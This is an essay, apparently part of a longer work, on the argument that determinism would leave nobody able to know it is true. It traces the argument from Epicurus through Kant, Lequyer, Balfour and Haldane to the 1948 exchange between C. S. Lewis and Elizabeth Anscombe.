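# Whether a Deterministic Mind Can Have Reliable Knowledge

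## The argument and the terms it depends on

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. People's beliefs are part of the world. So if determinism is true, conditions that held long before a person's birth settled everything that person would ever believe, including whatever he or she believes about determinism. Since Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, some philosophers have thought that this puts determinists in an impossible position, because the truth of their thesis would take away anyone's grounds for accepting it. The argument comes in many forms. Ted Honderich distinguished eight, as Zanetti (2019) notes in *Determinism and Judgment*. A modern version that runs through the brain goes like this:

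1. Earlier brain states and the laws of physics fix every belief a person holds.
2. Those causes would operate whether or not the belief were true.
3. So a belief that is true is true by accident.
4. A belief that is true by accident is not knowledge.
5. The belief in determinism is a belief like any other. So if determinism is true, nobody knows that it is.

Step 1 applies determinism to creatures whose beliefs depend on their brains. Most philosophers would accept step 4 or something close to it, since a lucky guess is the standard example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. The main dispute is over step 2, partly because it can mean two things.

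### Two readings of step 2

Both meanings appear in *The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille or, Determinism and Rationality*, which opens with a thought experiment. A student called Sam lets a neuropsychology professor, Doctor DeVille, wire him to a machine. DeVille shows Sam a series of arguments and asks which are good. The machine produces each of Sam's answers and his feeling that it is obviously right, but nothing in its workings links the answers to the truth. If Sam checks an answer, the machine controls the checking too. Once DeVille has explained this, Sam has no good reason to trust any of his answers, even if all of them happen to be correct. The paper's thesis is that if determinism were true, we would all be in Sam's position on every subject.

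One reason given in the paper for likening an ordinary brain to DeVille's machine is that the causes of a belief are not themselves reasons. A complete physical account of how someone came to believe a conclusion would list earlier physical states and laws, without having to mention that the evidence was strong or the inference valid. Validity would not cause the belief, and good reasons would matter only so far as they happened to accompany the brain states that did. Robert Nozick objected to this line of thought in 1974, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Never Mind* (2010). He wrote that the causes of a belief might be unconnected with any reasons for it, but that they might instead "go through" reasons and be effective only to the extent that the reasons are good.

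The paper's other answer is that the causes of a belief do not vary with the facts, because the processes behind it would presumably have led the person to the same belief if the facts had been different. This answer depends heavily on that presumption, which is about what would have happened in other circumstances and has nothing to do with whether the causes count as reasons. Swinburne (2019), in *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical*, gives an example that isolates this point. You look through a telescope and believe you are seeing a distant star. Then you learn that a fault in the telescope caused the experience. Unless you have other evidence for the star, you stop believing in it, because your experience turns out not to be linked to the star.

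Either complaint can apply without the other. Chevarie-Cossette (2019) remarks in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons* that scholars before Galileo had good reasons to accept Aristotelian physics. Those reasons led them to a false theory. A guard dog's barking, by contrast, varies reliably with the presence of strangers, though few people suppose that the dog has weighed the evidence. So an answer to one reading of step 2 may not answer the other.

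### What determinism says

Does determinism by itself give us step 2, on either reading? That depends on the exact content of the thesis. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, defined it as the conjunction of two clauses:

- However one picks an instant, some proposition describes the state of the whole physical world at that moment.
- If A and B are any two such propositions, then A together with the laws of physics entails B.

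To say that A and the laws entail B is to say that there is no possible situation in which A and the laws are true and B is false. The entailment runs in both directions in time, so the present fixes the past as well as the future. (Some definitions, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, cover later times only. The difference is harmless here, since the causes of a belief come before it.)

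Van Inwagen had to restrict the word "state" to stop determinism from becoming trivial. If a description of the world right now could include the clause "and Jones will raise his left hand in ten seconds", the present would fix the future whatever the laws were. So he required that the state at one time, taken alone, have no logical consequences for any other time. He also required that every observable change, such as a man raising his hand, involve a change of state. With these restrictions, whether the present fixes the future depends on the laws. If nature obeyed only rules like "force is approximately equal to mass times acceleration", determinism would be false. His term "laws of physics" covers laws of nature generally, including those of chemistry, but excludes any laws there might be about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents.

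This definition matters for the argument in two ways. The states it mentions are states of the whole world. Earlier brain states alone do not fix the next belief, because light and sound keep arriving from outside, so step 1 is really shorthand for the brain plus everything that acts on it. And the definition does not imply that a belief's causes stay the same whatever the facts. It implies that, given this past and these laws, this belief had to occur. Take away the tree you are looking at, and in a deterministic world the past or the laws would have to be different too, and your belief might well be different along with them. Anyone who wants the second reading of step 2 has to argue for it separately. (The belief in determinism itself is an awkward case, since it is hard to say what anybody would notice if determinism were false.)

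### Determinism, naturalism and the physical mind

Authors in this debate conflate determinism with two other theses. Naturalism is the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Physicalism about the mind is the view that beliefs and other mental states are physical, or depend wholly on physical states. Many philosophers hold all three, and *Determinism and Luck* describes a family of views that combine them, but it lists them as separate commitments.

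These claims are separate from determinism because any of them could be true without it, and it could be true without them. If radioactive atoms decay by pure chance, a world can be wholly natural and contain wholly physical minds without being deterministic. Conversely, Zaborowski (2025), in *What if Determinism is True?*, finds a kind of determinism in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where the fate of immaterial souls depends on how skilfully their charioteers drive.

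The argument's target shifts partly because writers use the terms differently. Karl Popper, as Chevarie-Cossette points out, used "physical determinism" as a name for physicalism. Writers have also used the same style of argument against different positions. Slagle (2016), in *The Epistemological Skyhook*, treats it as a single recurring argument against determinism, naturalism or both. Swinburne argues against the causal closure of the physical, the doctrine that only physical events cause physical events. He argues that nobody can justify a scientific theory without relying on memory and testimony, and that relying on these means assuming that experiences and intentions, which are mental events, have caused events in brains, which the closure doctrine denies. This objection to the doctrine would still apply if physics involved some chance.

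So for any version of the argument, we should ask which thesis creates the problem. If the complaint is that physical causes are not reasons, determinism seems irrelevant, since a neuron that fires by chance is no more a reason than one that fires by necessity. The complaint, if it works at all, also works against a physical mind in a world where some events happen by chance. The philosopher Pruss (2021) makes a similar point about reliability. He sees no reason to think human thinking is more or less likely to be sound if determinism is true than if it is false.

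### Knowledge, justification and reliability

Pruss objects to the argument with the example of a guard dog, which can also illustrate the remaining terms. A woman wakes at night to her dog's barking and concludes that there is an intruder in the yard. Her belief is true, but it might not be knowledge.

Suppose a woman hears a dog bark and correctly concludes that there is a burglar. If the dog barks at intruders and sleeps through nearly everything else, she formed her belief by a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs in the conditions where she uses it, and it is natural to say that she knows there is a burglar. If the dog instead barks at nothing at two every night, her belief is true only because the burglar happened to choose that hour. Steps 3 and 4 refer to this kind of accident.

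Justification is whatever makes a belief proper to hold, and a justified belief can still be false. For example, a woman may be justified in believing that someone is at the door because her usually reliable dog is barking, even if this time it is barking at a fox. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists say that any adequate account of justification or knowledge has to mention the reliability of the process that produced the belief, or something close to that. On the usual version of this view, the woman need not have checked the dog's record. Other philosophers require her to have a reason she could give if asked, or to have done her duty as a thinker by not jumping to conclusions.

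The numbered argument concludes that nobody *knows* determinism to be true. A determinist could accept this and say that the belief is still justified, even if it falls short of knowledge. To answer that reply, the critic has to claim that a determinist who thinks the matter through is in the same position as Sam. Sam may have been justified in trusting his own judgement at first, but he loses that justification when DeVille tells him about the machine.

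### Self-refuting claims and self-defeating beliefs

A claim is self-refuting when it is false because it applies to itself. For example, "No universal proposition is true" is itself a universal proposition, so it cannot be true. Critics often call determinism self-refuting, but it contains no contradiction of this kind. A universe could coherently be deterministic even if nobody in it could find that out. Zaborowski therefore says that it is the determinist who may be self-refuting.

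The better word is "self-defeating", which applies to beliefs. Chevarie-Cossette's *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (2019) introduces it with the example of Tommy, a philosophy student. One day Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, and his believing it makes it false. Another time he comes to believe that he will acquire no justified beliefs that day. This belief could be true, but if it is, it is unjustified, because he acquired it that day.

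Tommy's third mishap shows that the grounds of a belief matter. He decides that he is hopeless at remembering the distant past. His evidence is a memory from the age of eight, when his best friend's name slipped his mind on four occasions. He may well be right about his memory, and someone else's testimony could support the belief. A distant memory of his own cannot. With this in view, Chevarie-Cossette defines a belief that p, held on certain grounds, as self-defeating if either of these is the case:

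- the fact that the person believes p on those grounds ensures that p is false, or
- the truth of p would ensure that the person believes it inadequately, meaning irrationally or unreasonably.

Believing in determinism does not make it false, so the critic has to rely on the second clause. The critic's claim is also broader than the one about Tommy's memory, because the causes described in steps 1 and 2 would undermine any grounds the determinist might offer.

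The philosopher Bart Streumer, writing about the theory that there are no reasons for anything, noticed that even if the theory's truth would rule out any reason to believe it, there may still be such reasons, because the theory may be false. Chevarie-Cossette replies that things change for someone who *knows* that if the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. Such a person knows that any reason for the theory would be misleading, since it could exist only if the theory were false. Relying on it would be like listening to an informant who either works for the enemy or has no information. The same reasoning would apply to determinism if the critic could establish the corresponding conditional.

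Even if determinism ruled out knowledge, it might still be true. To refute it, the critic also needs the premise that people do have knowledge, or at least that it is rational for them to trust their own thinking. Pruss gives a short version of the full argument: if determinism is true, all our thinking is determined; if our thinking is determined, it is irrational to trust its conclusions; it is not irrational to trust them; so determinism is false. Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, which Montagner (2025) describes in *Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism* as starting from the possibility of knowledge and rejecting whatever would rule knowledge out.

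### Three questions

People can easily mistake an answer to one version of the argument for an answer to all of them. Asking which of three questions a version raises clears up much of the confusion.

*Do determined beliefs match the facts?* Pruss thinks that learning whether a dog's thinking is determined would make no difference to our trust in its barking, and he sees no reason to treat our own thinking differently. James Reilly, a reader of the blog, objected that a bark concerns the dog's immediate surroundings. He argued that we can trust a deterministic mechanism about those surroundings and still doubt that it leads to true views in philosophy, where people who presumably have the same kind of mechanism reach wildly different conclusions. Pruss answered that adding indeterminism does not make philosophy look any more reliable.

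Accuracy does not settle whether determined beliefs are held for reasons, since a belief could be right every time without depending on the believer's grasp of the evidence. A person cannot settle it by reviewing the reasons and judging them good, either. According to *The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille*, that judgment would be another product of the same physical process, and no more trustworthy than the belief it was meant to check.

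*Can anyone hold the believer to a standard?* We criticise people for believing carelessly, which suggests that they ought to have thought better. If people have a duty only when they can fulfil it, and determinism means that nobody could have thought otherwise, the criticism seems misplaced. Lockie, a libertarian (someone who holds that free will exists and requires determinism to be false), takes justification to consist in reasoning as one ought, and concludes that it requires freedom of thought. The DeVille paper makes a similar demand in a footnote, arguing that we would be no better off even if the processes behind our beliefs were essentially rational, because rational belief has to come from a free and autonomous reason. This demand goes well beyond step 2, since a belief whose causes vary with the facts and include good reasons could still fail to meet it.

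The third question is hardest for hard determinists, who accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if determinism is true, can say that determinism leaves in place whatever freedom thinking requires. Hard determinists cannot give this answer. According to Chevarie-Cossette, they have to show that determinism is incompatible with free will yet compatible with rationality.

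## From Epicurus to Haldane: early versions of the argument

### Epicurus on criticism and responsibility

Epicurus left two arguments against people who think that everything happens by necessity. In one, a single sentence now known as Vatican Saying 40, he argues that a man who says everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because he has to admit that the denial happens by necessity too.

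The other comes from *On Nature*, Epicurus's main work, which ran to thirty-seven books. In the eighteenth century, excavators at Herculaneum found a library of carbonised papyrus rolls, including three badly damaged copies of the relevant book (usually numbered 25). David Sedley, in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism* (1983), re-read the papyri from scratch and combined them into one text, which still has gaps of up to about sixty words. In this passage Epicurus says that the determinist argues "on the assumption that his opponent is himself responsible for talking nonsense". Chevarie-Cossette points out that the Greek for "responsible" here means "because of himself", as opposed to because of something external.

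These complaints are different. In the saying, the determinist has no right to criticise anyone, whereas in *On Nature* he does criticise people and thereby assumes something his theory denies.

Epicurus then considers how the determinist might try to escape this objection. Cassius (2020), a forum post in *Graphic*, reproduces Sedley's English translation of this part. The determinist might say that his own arguing is also necessitated and, if challenged, say the same about that statement, and so on forever. Epicurus answers that this does not help as long as the man keeps crediting himself with reasoning correctly and his opponent with reasoning incorrectly. To be consistent, he would have to attribute his actions to necessity instead of himself. Or he might use the word "necessity" for what the rest of us call our own agency, but then he is "merely changing a name".

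Epicurus also makes a practical argument. He says the thinkers who first held necessity and accident responsible for everything could live normally only because they forgot their doctrine whenever they acted. Scholars disagree about his target. Chevarie-Cossette takes it to be the Stoics, but Sedley thinks Epicurus was reacting to the tradition of Democritus, the earlier philosopher whose theory of atoms he had adopted and modified. Epicurus's reference to the *first* people who explained the world by causes suits Democritus better than the Stoics, who were Epicurus's contemporaries.

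### The premise that Epicurus needs

Neither text mentions knowledge. Sedley compares Epicurus with the Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse. Lucretius attacks sceptics in much the same sequence, with a self-refutation argument, then one about language, then one about practice. He says that someone who thinks he knows nothing cannot know even that. The sceptic's thesis applies directly to his own claim to know it because it is about knowledge. Since the determinist's thesis is about causes, Epicurus needs a further premise linking causes to knowledge to reach a conclusion about knowledge.

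One candidate for the missing premise is that we can fairly criticise people only for what they could have avoided. That may be true of blame, but a teacher can mark a sum wrong without supposing that the child could have got it right on that occasion, and the teacher still knows the answer. On this premise, the determinist cannot fairly scold his opponents, but he may still believe that they are mistaken. A commenter in the forum thread that Cassius started makes a similar point, that plenty of determinists would readily admit they are not responsible for reasoning correctly. Epicurus seems to leave this option open when he describes what the determinist would have to do to be consistent.

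A stronger candidate is that believing something rationally requires free will. Chevarie-Cossette suggests that this links the two texts. Anyone who tries to persuade an opponent appeals to the opponent's rationality, and if rationality requires free will, a determinist who denies free will has to presume that his own doctrine is false. Epicurus's conclusion would then follow. The opponent would also be irrelevant, since a determinist thinking alone would have the same problem.

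Chevarie-Cossette doubts the premise that rationality requires free will, for two reasons. You cannot help accepting the conclusion of a knockdown argument, yet accepting it is not irrational. And a heroin addict in rehabilitation acts rationally in taking the safe dose a doctor provides, whether or not the addict has the self-control to refuse it. If neither compulsion nor a lack of inner freedom rules out rationality, it is hard to see why a lack of free will should. These examples do not settle the matter, because a libertarian could reply that the person convinced by the knockdown argument was free earlier, when deciding how carefully to examine it. But they do put the burden on the Epicurean to explain what kind of freedom reasoning needs, and why.

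Karl Popper proposed a different link in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*. He read Epicurus as holding that our opinions are not worth taking seriously if they result from something other than the free judgement of reason, "or the weighing of reasons, of the pros and cons". These are two different conditions, and a determinist can agree that an opinion is worthless unless the person weighed the reasons for it, then add that brains are caused to weigh reasons. Only the demand for *free* judgement conflicts with determinism, so that demand needs support. Lockie has since tried to support it by appealing to the duties of a thinker, while Ted Honderich took Epicurus to be worried about whether determined people are free to inquire.

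Epicurus's physics also ruled out determinism. He held that atoms occasionally swerve by a minimal amount, at no fixed place or time. The swerve would break the chain of necessity, but it is not obvious how it could improve anyone's reasoning. Sedley remarks that a random element in our atoms might make us "thoroughly eccentric". He also argues that scholars have made too much of the swerve, since Epicurus had more interesting arguments against determinism. The arguments in *On Nature* are a large part of what Sedley has in mind.

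### Kant and what a thinker must assume

Immanuel Kant asked what people must assume about themselves in order to make judgments. In the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claims that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of outside influences. When you divide 91 by 7, get 13, and conclude that 91 isn't prime, you cannot at the same time regard that conclusion as an impulse from outside your reasoning. If you did, Kant thinks, you would be attributing the judgment to the impulse and not to your reason. He infers that a rational being must also regard its will as free when it acts.

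This does not prove that anyone is free, and Kant did not say that it did. He explains in a footnote that he assumes freedom only as an idea on which rational beings base their actions, so that he need not prove it theoretically. That was enough to show that the moral law binds us, he thought, because a being who can act only under the idea of its own freedom is bound by the same laws as a being who really is free. Kant accepted that natural causes determine every human action we can observe, but he made room for freedom by distinguishing people as they appear in experience from people as they are in themselves.

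Kant came closer to Epicurus in 1783, when he reviewed a book by Johann Heinrich Schulz, a clergyman who believed that everything happens by necessity. Kant objected that Schulz, in arguing for this, had tacitly assumed that his own understanding could judge on objective grounds and was not controlled by merely subjective causes. According to *The Epistemological Skyhook (Chapter One)* (2019), a blogger's summary of Slagle's book, Slagle thinks Epicurus and Kant both offered arguments similar in structure to the one he calls the skyhook. That argument holds that people can believe determinism or naturalism only by presupposing a standpoint that their position denies.

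How much a determinist must concede to Kant depends on what counts as an outside influence. When you conclude that 91 is not prime because you have seen that 7 times 13 makes 91, the calculation causes your conclusion, and nothing about this seems alien to reason. A determinist can therefore accept that we must regard our judgments as products of our reasoning. Kant's demand is stronger if he means that thinkers must regard their reasoning as independent of all natural causes. In *Kant on Freedom and Rational Agency* (2023), Markus Kohl reads him as making this stronger demand for both factual judgments and moral choices. Even if Kohl is right about Kant, the demand concerns what we must presuppose, and a presupposition we can't avoid could still be false.

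### Lequyer's four cases

The French philosopher Jules Lequyer (1814–1862) accepted that nobody could prove either necessity or freedom. He distinguished four cases, since a person can affirm either hypothesis and can do so either by necessity or freely. His friend Charles Renouvier made these cases known after Lequyer's death.

| What the person affirms | How | What follows, according to Lequyer |
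|---|---|---|
| Necessity | By necessity | The belief is true, but necessity makes other people believe the opposite, so the believer has no way to be sure. |
| Freedom | By necessity | The belief is false, though it supports morality. |
| Necessity | Freely | The belief is false, and the person has used freedom to deny freedom. |
| Freedom | Freely | The belief is true, and the person can take responsibility for seeking the truth. |

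Lequyer chose to affirm freedom, and to affirm it freely. The table gives him a motive, much as Pascal's wager does for believing in God, but such a motive isn't evidence. The four cases also omit the possibility that freedom exists but a particular person's belief in it is compelled. That belief would then be true even though it was held by necessity.

Only the case in the top row bears on whether a determinist can know anything. Lequyer objects there that necessity produces truth and error alike. This is true in the sense that physical laws govern an accurate thermometer and a broken one equally, but the accurate one is still better. The determinist can say that people who have looked carefully at the evidence are like the accurate thermometer. Lequyer could fairly ask how anyone knows which kind of thermometer he is, but believers in freedom face the same question, since free people also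 disagree with each other and at most one side in a disagreement is right.

### Balfour: beliefs as products of nature

By the 1870s, Darwin's theory had given the argument a new target. Arthur Balfour, who later became British prime minister, included a chapter on naturalism and reason in an 1879 book, and Graham Oppy's *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason* reproduces its core. Balfour speaks on behalf of evolutionists, who start from certain basic beliefs, such as trust in observation. From these they infer that a natural order exists and produces all beliefs, including the basic ones. But according to this theory, any belief that nature produces must be doubtful. Balfour calls this position "self-destructive" because the evolutionists have relied on the certainty of their starting points to show that those starting points are doubtful.

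For Balfour, the problem comes from where beliefs originate. Unlike Epicurus, he is not concerned with responsibility or blame, and his argument does not depend on necessity.

Oppy replies that evolutionists need not be certain of their starting points. They can hold that their view of nature is more plausible than its competitors, and even give it a probability only negligibly short of 1, while admitting that it could be wrong. This is a good answer if "doubtful" means "less than certain", as most of what scientists believe is. But Balfour could say that the theory makes basic beliefs doubtful in a stronger sense, so that they are no more likely to be true than false. Then lowering one's confidence slightly would not be enough. The extract, however, gives no reason to think that evolution makes our beliefs that doubtful. Balfour would have to show that a natural process for forming beliefs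 is likely to go wrong, not merely that it could.

### Haldane: the laws of chemistry and the laws of logic

The most famous short statement of the argument comes from "When I Am Dead", a 1927 essay by the British geneticist and popular science writer J. B. S. Haldane about whether anything of him would survive his death. He thought he probably wouldn't survive as an individual mind, but he also thought it very unlikely that mind is a mere by-product of matter. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he argued, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. The chemistry of his brain might be in order even if his reasoning was bad. He would then have no reason to believe that his brain was made of atoms. To avoid sawing off the branch he was sitting on, as he put it, he had to believe that matter does not wholly condition the mind.

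Haldane (1932) repeats the argument in an essay on materialism in *The Inequality of Man*. If materialism is true, he says, we cannot know that it is true, because opinions that result from brain chemistry "are determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic". One example he adds is his belief that he is writing with real ink on real paper. On a materialist view, he can say only that the chemical processes that go with this belief tend to make his brain last longer, and illusions might do that too. Another example is belief in transubstantiation (the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ). Between about 1400 and 1550, people whose brains lacked the processes associated with this belief risked having their brains "rapidly oxidized at a high temperature". In the following century, disbelief had a similar survival value. Yet Haldane notes that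 if the doctrine was true before the Reformation, Luther and Calvin did not make it false.

The slogan about chemistry and logic concerns whether physical causes leave any room for reasons. The burning of heretics raises a different worry, that a cause can make a belief useful whether or not it is true. The case is unusual because the danger came entirely from other people's opinions, whereas someone with false beliefs about where a fire is risks being burned in any century.

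Haldane's last example is a "super-biochemist" who builds a working copy of him, atom for atom. On a materialist view the copy would have all his memories, and Haldane says that he does not see how knowledge would then be possible. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because the copy would seem to remember a childhood it never had, and would be just as confident about it as Haldane was about his own. If so, the example proves less than he wanted. The copy's memories are false because the events never happened to it. Haldane's own memories came from the events he remembered, and a materialist can say that this difference is why he has knowledge and the copy doesn't.

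Haldane objected to the idea that physical processes determine beliefs, not to determinism in general. In the same essay he says that the scientific study of behaviour makes it clear that most human actions, and most moral choices in particular, "are rigidly determined". He also discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's suggestion that free will might be the same thing as the unpredictability of atoms, and finds it unhelpful to a biologist, who is looking for regularities.

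Oppy objects to the phrase "determined wholly by the motions of atoms in my brain". He holds that mental processes are processes in networks of neurons that evolution, society and a person's surroundings have shaped, and that are causally connected to those surroundings. A description of the atoms inside the skull leaves most of this out. He also denies that small-scale events determine large-scale ones. Not every determinist could agree with that, but all of them could use his point about surroundings. If the ink on the page helps to cause Haldane's belief that there is ink on the page, Haldane can defend the belief on more grounds than that it helps his brain survive.

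### Why Haldane changed his mind

Haldane soon found his argument less convincing. When his essay on materialism was reprinted in a 1934 volume, he said so in a new footnote, as Arend Smilde (2011) records in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, Miracles*. In his preface to the volume, Haldane explained that materialism had become more plausible to him because physics had shown that matter lacks various properties that metaphysicians had attributed to it. He had also begun to absorb the Marxist philosophy of dialectical materialism, which he thought far more plausible than mechanistic materialism.

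In 1940 Haldane explained his conversion in an essay called "Why I am a Materialist". He wrote that fifteen years earlier he had been a materialist in practice but not in theory. According to the philosopher Victor Reppert, in *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), Haldane did not rebut his old argument in the essay. C. S. Lewis, whom Haldane regarded as a danger to clear thinking, quoted the 1927 passage prominently in his book *Miracles* in 1947.

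Haldane answered his own argument in 1954, in a *Literary Guide* article called "I Repent an Error". According to a summary by Benjamin Fain, which Reppert quotes, Haldane argued that computers obey the laws of physics and still act in full accordance with the laws of logic. Since we can compare the brain to a computer, a human being can be both physical and logical.

This works against Haldane's 1932 slogan because the laws of logic do not cause anything. They specify which conclusions follow from which premises, and someone who commits a fallacy has not broken them in the way that a planet would break the law of gravity by flying off its orbit. Haldane had written as if a brain controlled by chemistry could not also follow logic. The laws of physics fix what a calculating machine does when someone enters 7 times 13. Whether the result is correct is a further question, but a well-built machine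 will give the correct answer without any interruption of the physics.

A single working computer refutes the claim that physical determination excludes logical correctness, but it doesn't show that human brains are built to reach logically correct answers or that a machine grasps the reasons for its answers. It also has no bearing on Epicurus's complaint in *On Nature*, because nobody holds a calculator responsible for its mistakes. Popper agreed that the example defeated Haldane's argument as it stood, but he pointed out that human minds had designed computers to follow logic, and he tried to rebuild the argument on that basis.

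## C. S. Lewis's argument and Elizabeth Anscombe's reply

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and popular defender of Christianity, quoted Haldane in *Miracles* (1947) but preferred a different version of the argument. Lewis's objection was that atoms presumably don't reason, so they can produce a belief only by compulsion; he did not object to their being material. He made his own argument in the book's third chapter, "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist". Most copies in circulation contain a later rewrite of it, but Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) has put the original online.

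Lewis needed the argument because naturalists rule out miracles in advance. He took them to believe that nothing exists beyond nature and that every event is a necessary product of one interlocked system, so the naturalist he argues against is also a determinist.

### The argument of 1947

Lewis begins by claiming that we infer everything we know beyond our present sensations. We infer evolution from fossils, for example, and the existence of our own brains from what anatomists find in other skulls. So a theory that made it impossible to trust inference would destroy the case for itself.

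He then asks when an explanation of a belief counts against it. Two men think a certain dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. We take the first man seriously and discount the second. Lewis says this is because the first belief has a rational cause (an argument from observed facts) and the second has an irrational one (an association of ideas). He turns this into a general rule, which is the first step of his argument:

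1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
4. Naturalists arrived at naturalism by thinking. So if it is true, they have no valid grounds for it.

In support of step 1, Lewis says that we all apply the rule every day. When a man in an alcoholic delirium reports snakes in the house, nobody goes to look. Marxists and Freudians discredit opinions by tracing them to class interest or to childhood. In support of step 2, he says that the system of nature doesn't reason, so on the naturalist's view the finest scientific work has the same kind of cause as the thoughts of a man with a bit of bone pressing on his brain. Lewis concludes that if naturalists dismiss that man's thoughts because of what caused them, they must dismiss their own too.

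Lewis also considers an evolutionary reply. Perhaps some of our ancestors happened to think more accurately than others and survived for that reason, so human thought is now fairly reliable. Lewis answers that this is circular, because we know about heredity and the struggle for existence only by inference, and moving from "useful" to "true" requires another inference.

This would be a good answer to someone trying to prove, without assuming anything, that inference works. But nobody can do that, and Lewis says we must start by accepting logical thought as self-evident. A naturalist can start there too, and then offer evolution as an explanation of why reasoning works, not as a proof that it does. To rule this out, Lewis has to show that the explanation would discredit reasoning, and only the rule in step 1 implies that.

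### Anscombe's objections

Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein and a research fellow at Oxford, criticised the chapter in a paper she read to the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. Lewis, the club's president, was there to reply. Anscombe later reprinted the paper in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She was a Catholic and saw no good reason to accept naturalism, but she thought Lewis had not refuted it.

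Anscombe first objected to Lewis's use of the word "irrational", which he applied to every cause of belief that is not itself rational. She accepted that passion, self-interest and party loyalty are irrational causes, but thought that brain tumours, jaundice and arthritis are a different sort of thing. They are physical conditions, and we blame them for irrational beliefs only when we have found that the two regularly go together. For example, we ignore a delirious man's report of snakes because we already know that people in his condition see things that aren't there. Anscombe concluded that a causal explanation counts against a belief only if we know that opinions with that sort of cause are usually unreasonable.

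This removes most of the support for step 1. Lewis drew his rule from causes with a bad record, and physical causes in general don't have a bad record, since on the naturalist's view they also produced every belief that turned out to be right. Lewis might say that we can't rely on such records while all thinking is under suspicion, but that suspicion comes from his rule, which he based on such records.

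Anscombe next turned to the word "valid". You would explain it by giving examples of good and bad arguments and showing why the conclusions of the bad ones don't follow. You could still do this after learning that all thoughts have natural causes, so she asked what meaning of "valid" naturalism would take away. A full physiological account of Lewis's scientist would not contain the word, and neither would one of the patient with the bone. Lewis inferred that the two men's thoughts were equally irrational. Anscombe replied that such accounts describe thoughts merely as events, and that we would have to examine the scientist's argument to find out whether he reasoned well.

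In a 1985 talk, Anscombe compared a thought to a printed book, according to a summary by Gregory Bassham that Reppert reproduces in *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017). The printing machinery determines every word in the book, but nobody thinks this casts doubt on the contents. One of Reppert's readers objected that the author largely determined how the printers set up the press. The comparison does show that mechanical causes don't make an argument invalid, but the objection has some force. If we learned that the type had fallen into place by accident, we would stop relying on the book for information, so it matters to us that somebody's thinking lies behind the words.

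Anscombe had seen this difficulty in 1948. Lewis could grant that valid arguments would exist in a naturalist's world but still deny that anyone there would believe anything because of them. She offered him the example of a man who claims to have killed someone by an act of will, when in fact a sworn enemy shot the victim through the heart. The bullet fully explains the death and leaves nothing for the act of will to explain. If brain processes fully explain what a man believes, his reasoning may likewise seem to explain nothing.

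Anscombe replied that Lewis's argument assumes only one thing can count as "the explanation". An explanation is full only as an answer to a particular type of question. For example, if asked why she half-turned towards the door, Anscombe might say that she thought she saw a friend coming in. That explains the movement, but she doesn't know it by observing a regularity between two events, which is how she thought scientists establish causes. Similarly, a man who gives his reasons for a belief is not reporting a causal law, and no discovery of causal laws could show that the reasons weren't his. If they are good reasons, and genuinely his, then his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

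The difficulty lies in the phrase "genuinely his". A man might have seen the muzzle and noticed the messengers, but be so frightened of black dogs that he would have been just as certain without either. If asked why he thinks the dog is dangerous, he would sincerely mention the muzzle. That is a good reason, but it isn't why he holds the belief. Anscombe accepts that people's stated reasons can be a façade, and she thinks we find this out by getting them to examine themselves more closely. But this seems to mean getting them to look for what actually produced the belief. Reppert objects that she separated justification from causation too sharply, and that most naturalists today would follow Donald Davidson, who argued that reasons can be causes.

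### Lewis's response and the 1960 revision

In the discussion after the paper, Lewis said that recognising a ground could cause someone to assent to a conclusion, and that assent was rational only when it was caused this way. In a printed note, he conceded that "valid" had been a bad word and suggested "veridical" instead. He also accepted the distinction between causes and grounds, but said that it made his difficulty worse. He argued that thinking a conclusion is an event, and events happen because of earlier events, so it would seem that we never think anything because it follows from its grounds.

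Some of Lewis's friends described the debate as a horrible shock to him, whereas Anscombe remembered a sober discussion. Lewisiana's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'* cite a biography in which co-author Walter Hooper reports that Lewis and Anscombe each told him "I won."

Lewis rewrote the chapter for a paperback edition in 1960 and retitled it *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), Lewis kept the first six paragraphs, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones, and removed all twelve occurrences of "irrational".

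The new argument starts from two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives the cause of his illness. "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up" gives evidence of it, since staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis calls the first relation cause and effect, and the second ground and consequent. He argues that reasoning leads us to the truth only if each step follows from earlier ones as consequent from ground. But each step is also an event, and in nature every event has a cause. Good reasoning must therefore satisfy both relations at once, and it is hard to see how it could, because a belief can have a cause without having a proof, as delusions do. If a chain of causes going back to the beginning of time leads to a belief, it seems that a lack of grounds could not prevent it.

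Lewis argues that one thought can cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it. Being a ground is not enough, he says, because nobody who thinks "this is glass" goes on to draw every conclusion that follows. He calls this seeing an insight or an act of knowing, and he says that the truth known must, in a sense, be the only thing that determines it. He compares it to hearing, since if a cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I am not hearing anything. Similarly, if causes other than the truth known fully explain a conclusion, nobody has known it by insight. Lewis thinks naturalists must explain all our thinking by such other causes and so leave no room for insight.

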